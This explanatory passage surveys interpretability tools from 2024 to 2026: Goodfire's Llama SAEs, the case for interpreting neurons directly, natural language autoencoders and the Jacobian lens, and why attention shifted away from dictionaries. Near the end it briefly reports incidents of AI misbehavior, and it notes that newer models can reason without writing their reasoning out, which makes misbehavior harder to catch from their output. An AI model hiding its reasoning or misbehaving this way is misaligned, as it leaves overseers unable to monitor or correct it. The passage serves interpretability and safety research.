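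In December 2024, Goodfire added an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than any in Gemma Scope or Llama Scope, and made it available to developers through a hosted API. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) report removing about 3.5% of this SAE's latents because they were harmful or dead, compared with about 30% for Llama 3.1 8B. API users were therefore working with an edited dictionary and could not check what was missing.

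Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* released the weights for download in January 2025. Each model has one SAE, at layer 19 for the 8B model and layer 50 for the 70B model, so users cannot choose the layer.

In February 2026, Goodfire announced that it had deprecated the SAE website and API. This made experiments harder to repeat if they depended on the hosted service rather than the downloadable weights, which Zhenghao He and colleagues still used in their 2026 study.

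### The case for studying neurons directly

In November 2026, Goodfire researchers argued that dictionaries may not be needed. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputes the superposition hypothesis, the main reason for using SAEs. Some of the evidence for the hypothesis came from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

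Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main role, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related roles, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These preliminary figures depend on how much weight to give weak activations and on what counts as a single role. Cammarata presents the wider argument as a working hypothesis.

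*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so most of a neuron's influence seems to come from its strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a language model used it to predict which passages would activate the neuron. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is easy for a neuron with a narrow theme. A neuron for Colorado, for example, would be harder to predict if the alternatives were passages about other American states. In a harder test, the researchers switched neurons off and then substituted activations predicted from the descriptions. For strong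 activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

If these results hold up, neurons have practical advantages over dictionaries. They come with every model, so nobody has to train them or choose a width, L0 or seed, and they add no reconstruction error. Whether they are as easy to interpret is still disputed. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders were clearly more interpretable than neurons, but they used different models and older methods of describing neurons.

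### Other tools released in 2026

Natural language autoencoders replace the list of latents with ordinary text. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method to find training data that had made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer English questions in other languages. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* announced the release of the training code and trained autoencoders for several open models.

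A natural language autoencoder's written explanation is easier to read than a list of 50 labelled latents, but some of its statements may be false even when the reconstruction is accurate. The released versions also cover fewer layers than an SAE suite. The online demo for *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and Ong, 2026) offers layer 53 of a 70B Llama model and layer 41 of a 27B Gemma model.

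The Jacobian lens needs less training than a sparse autoencoder. A Jacobian is a matrix describing how small changes in an activation would change the model's output. Averaging it over many tokens gives one matrix per layer, which converts an activation into a list of words the model is likely to output. Anthropic released the code in July 2026, along with a demo on open models.

A few extreme values can distort such an average. If one entry of the matrix is 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8 on three tokens and −9 on a fourth, the average is −1.5, although the typical value is about 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for October describes a later version that groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, this mostly discards the groups that give poor results.

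Individuals can make these lenses for other models. For example, anicka shared *Jacobian lens for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct*, which was made with Anthropic's code and text from Wikipedia. Dictionaries still have an advantage over the lens, because a latent can represent a pattern that no single word describes.

### Why attention moved away from dictionaries

Neuronpedia's announcements, which once dealt mainly with SAEs, reflect the change. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, introduced natural language autoencoders in May 2026 and the Jacobian lens in July. In November it announced pages for 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

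The released suites probably did not cause this shift. It came after Gemma Scope 2 had given researchers far more dictionaries for newer models, so a shortage of suitable dictionaries is unlikely to explain it. The method's weak results are a better explanation, at least for Google DeepMind, which gave SAE research lower priority after its own negative findings.

The public suites also can't have caused Anthropic's change of direction, because the company trained private dictionaries for its own models. Lindsey (2026) explained in December's *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was moving away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks and towards safety work that could help within about 18 months. One reason was that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was working better.

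Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to the quality of dictionaries. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehavior by reading their output. Several incidents of AI misbehavior had also created a need to investigate what went wrong. These developments would have made faster tools more attractive even if SAEs had performed better.

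The focus on older models, by contrast, is only partly due to the available dictionaries. *JLence*, an independent reproduction of the Jacobian lens, ran on a laptop-class Apple chip and used Gemma 2 2B and 9B and two Qwen2.5 models. The lens needs no dictionary, so any open model that fit in 64 gigabytes of memory would have worked. Small, familiar models are convenient for many kinds of research, and researchers would probably have concentrated on Gemma 2 to some extent even without Gemma Scope.

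Work on SAEs has continued alongside the newer tools. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes a new kind, turn-averaged SAEs, and Neuronpedia added more SAEs in May and June.
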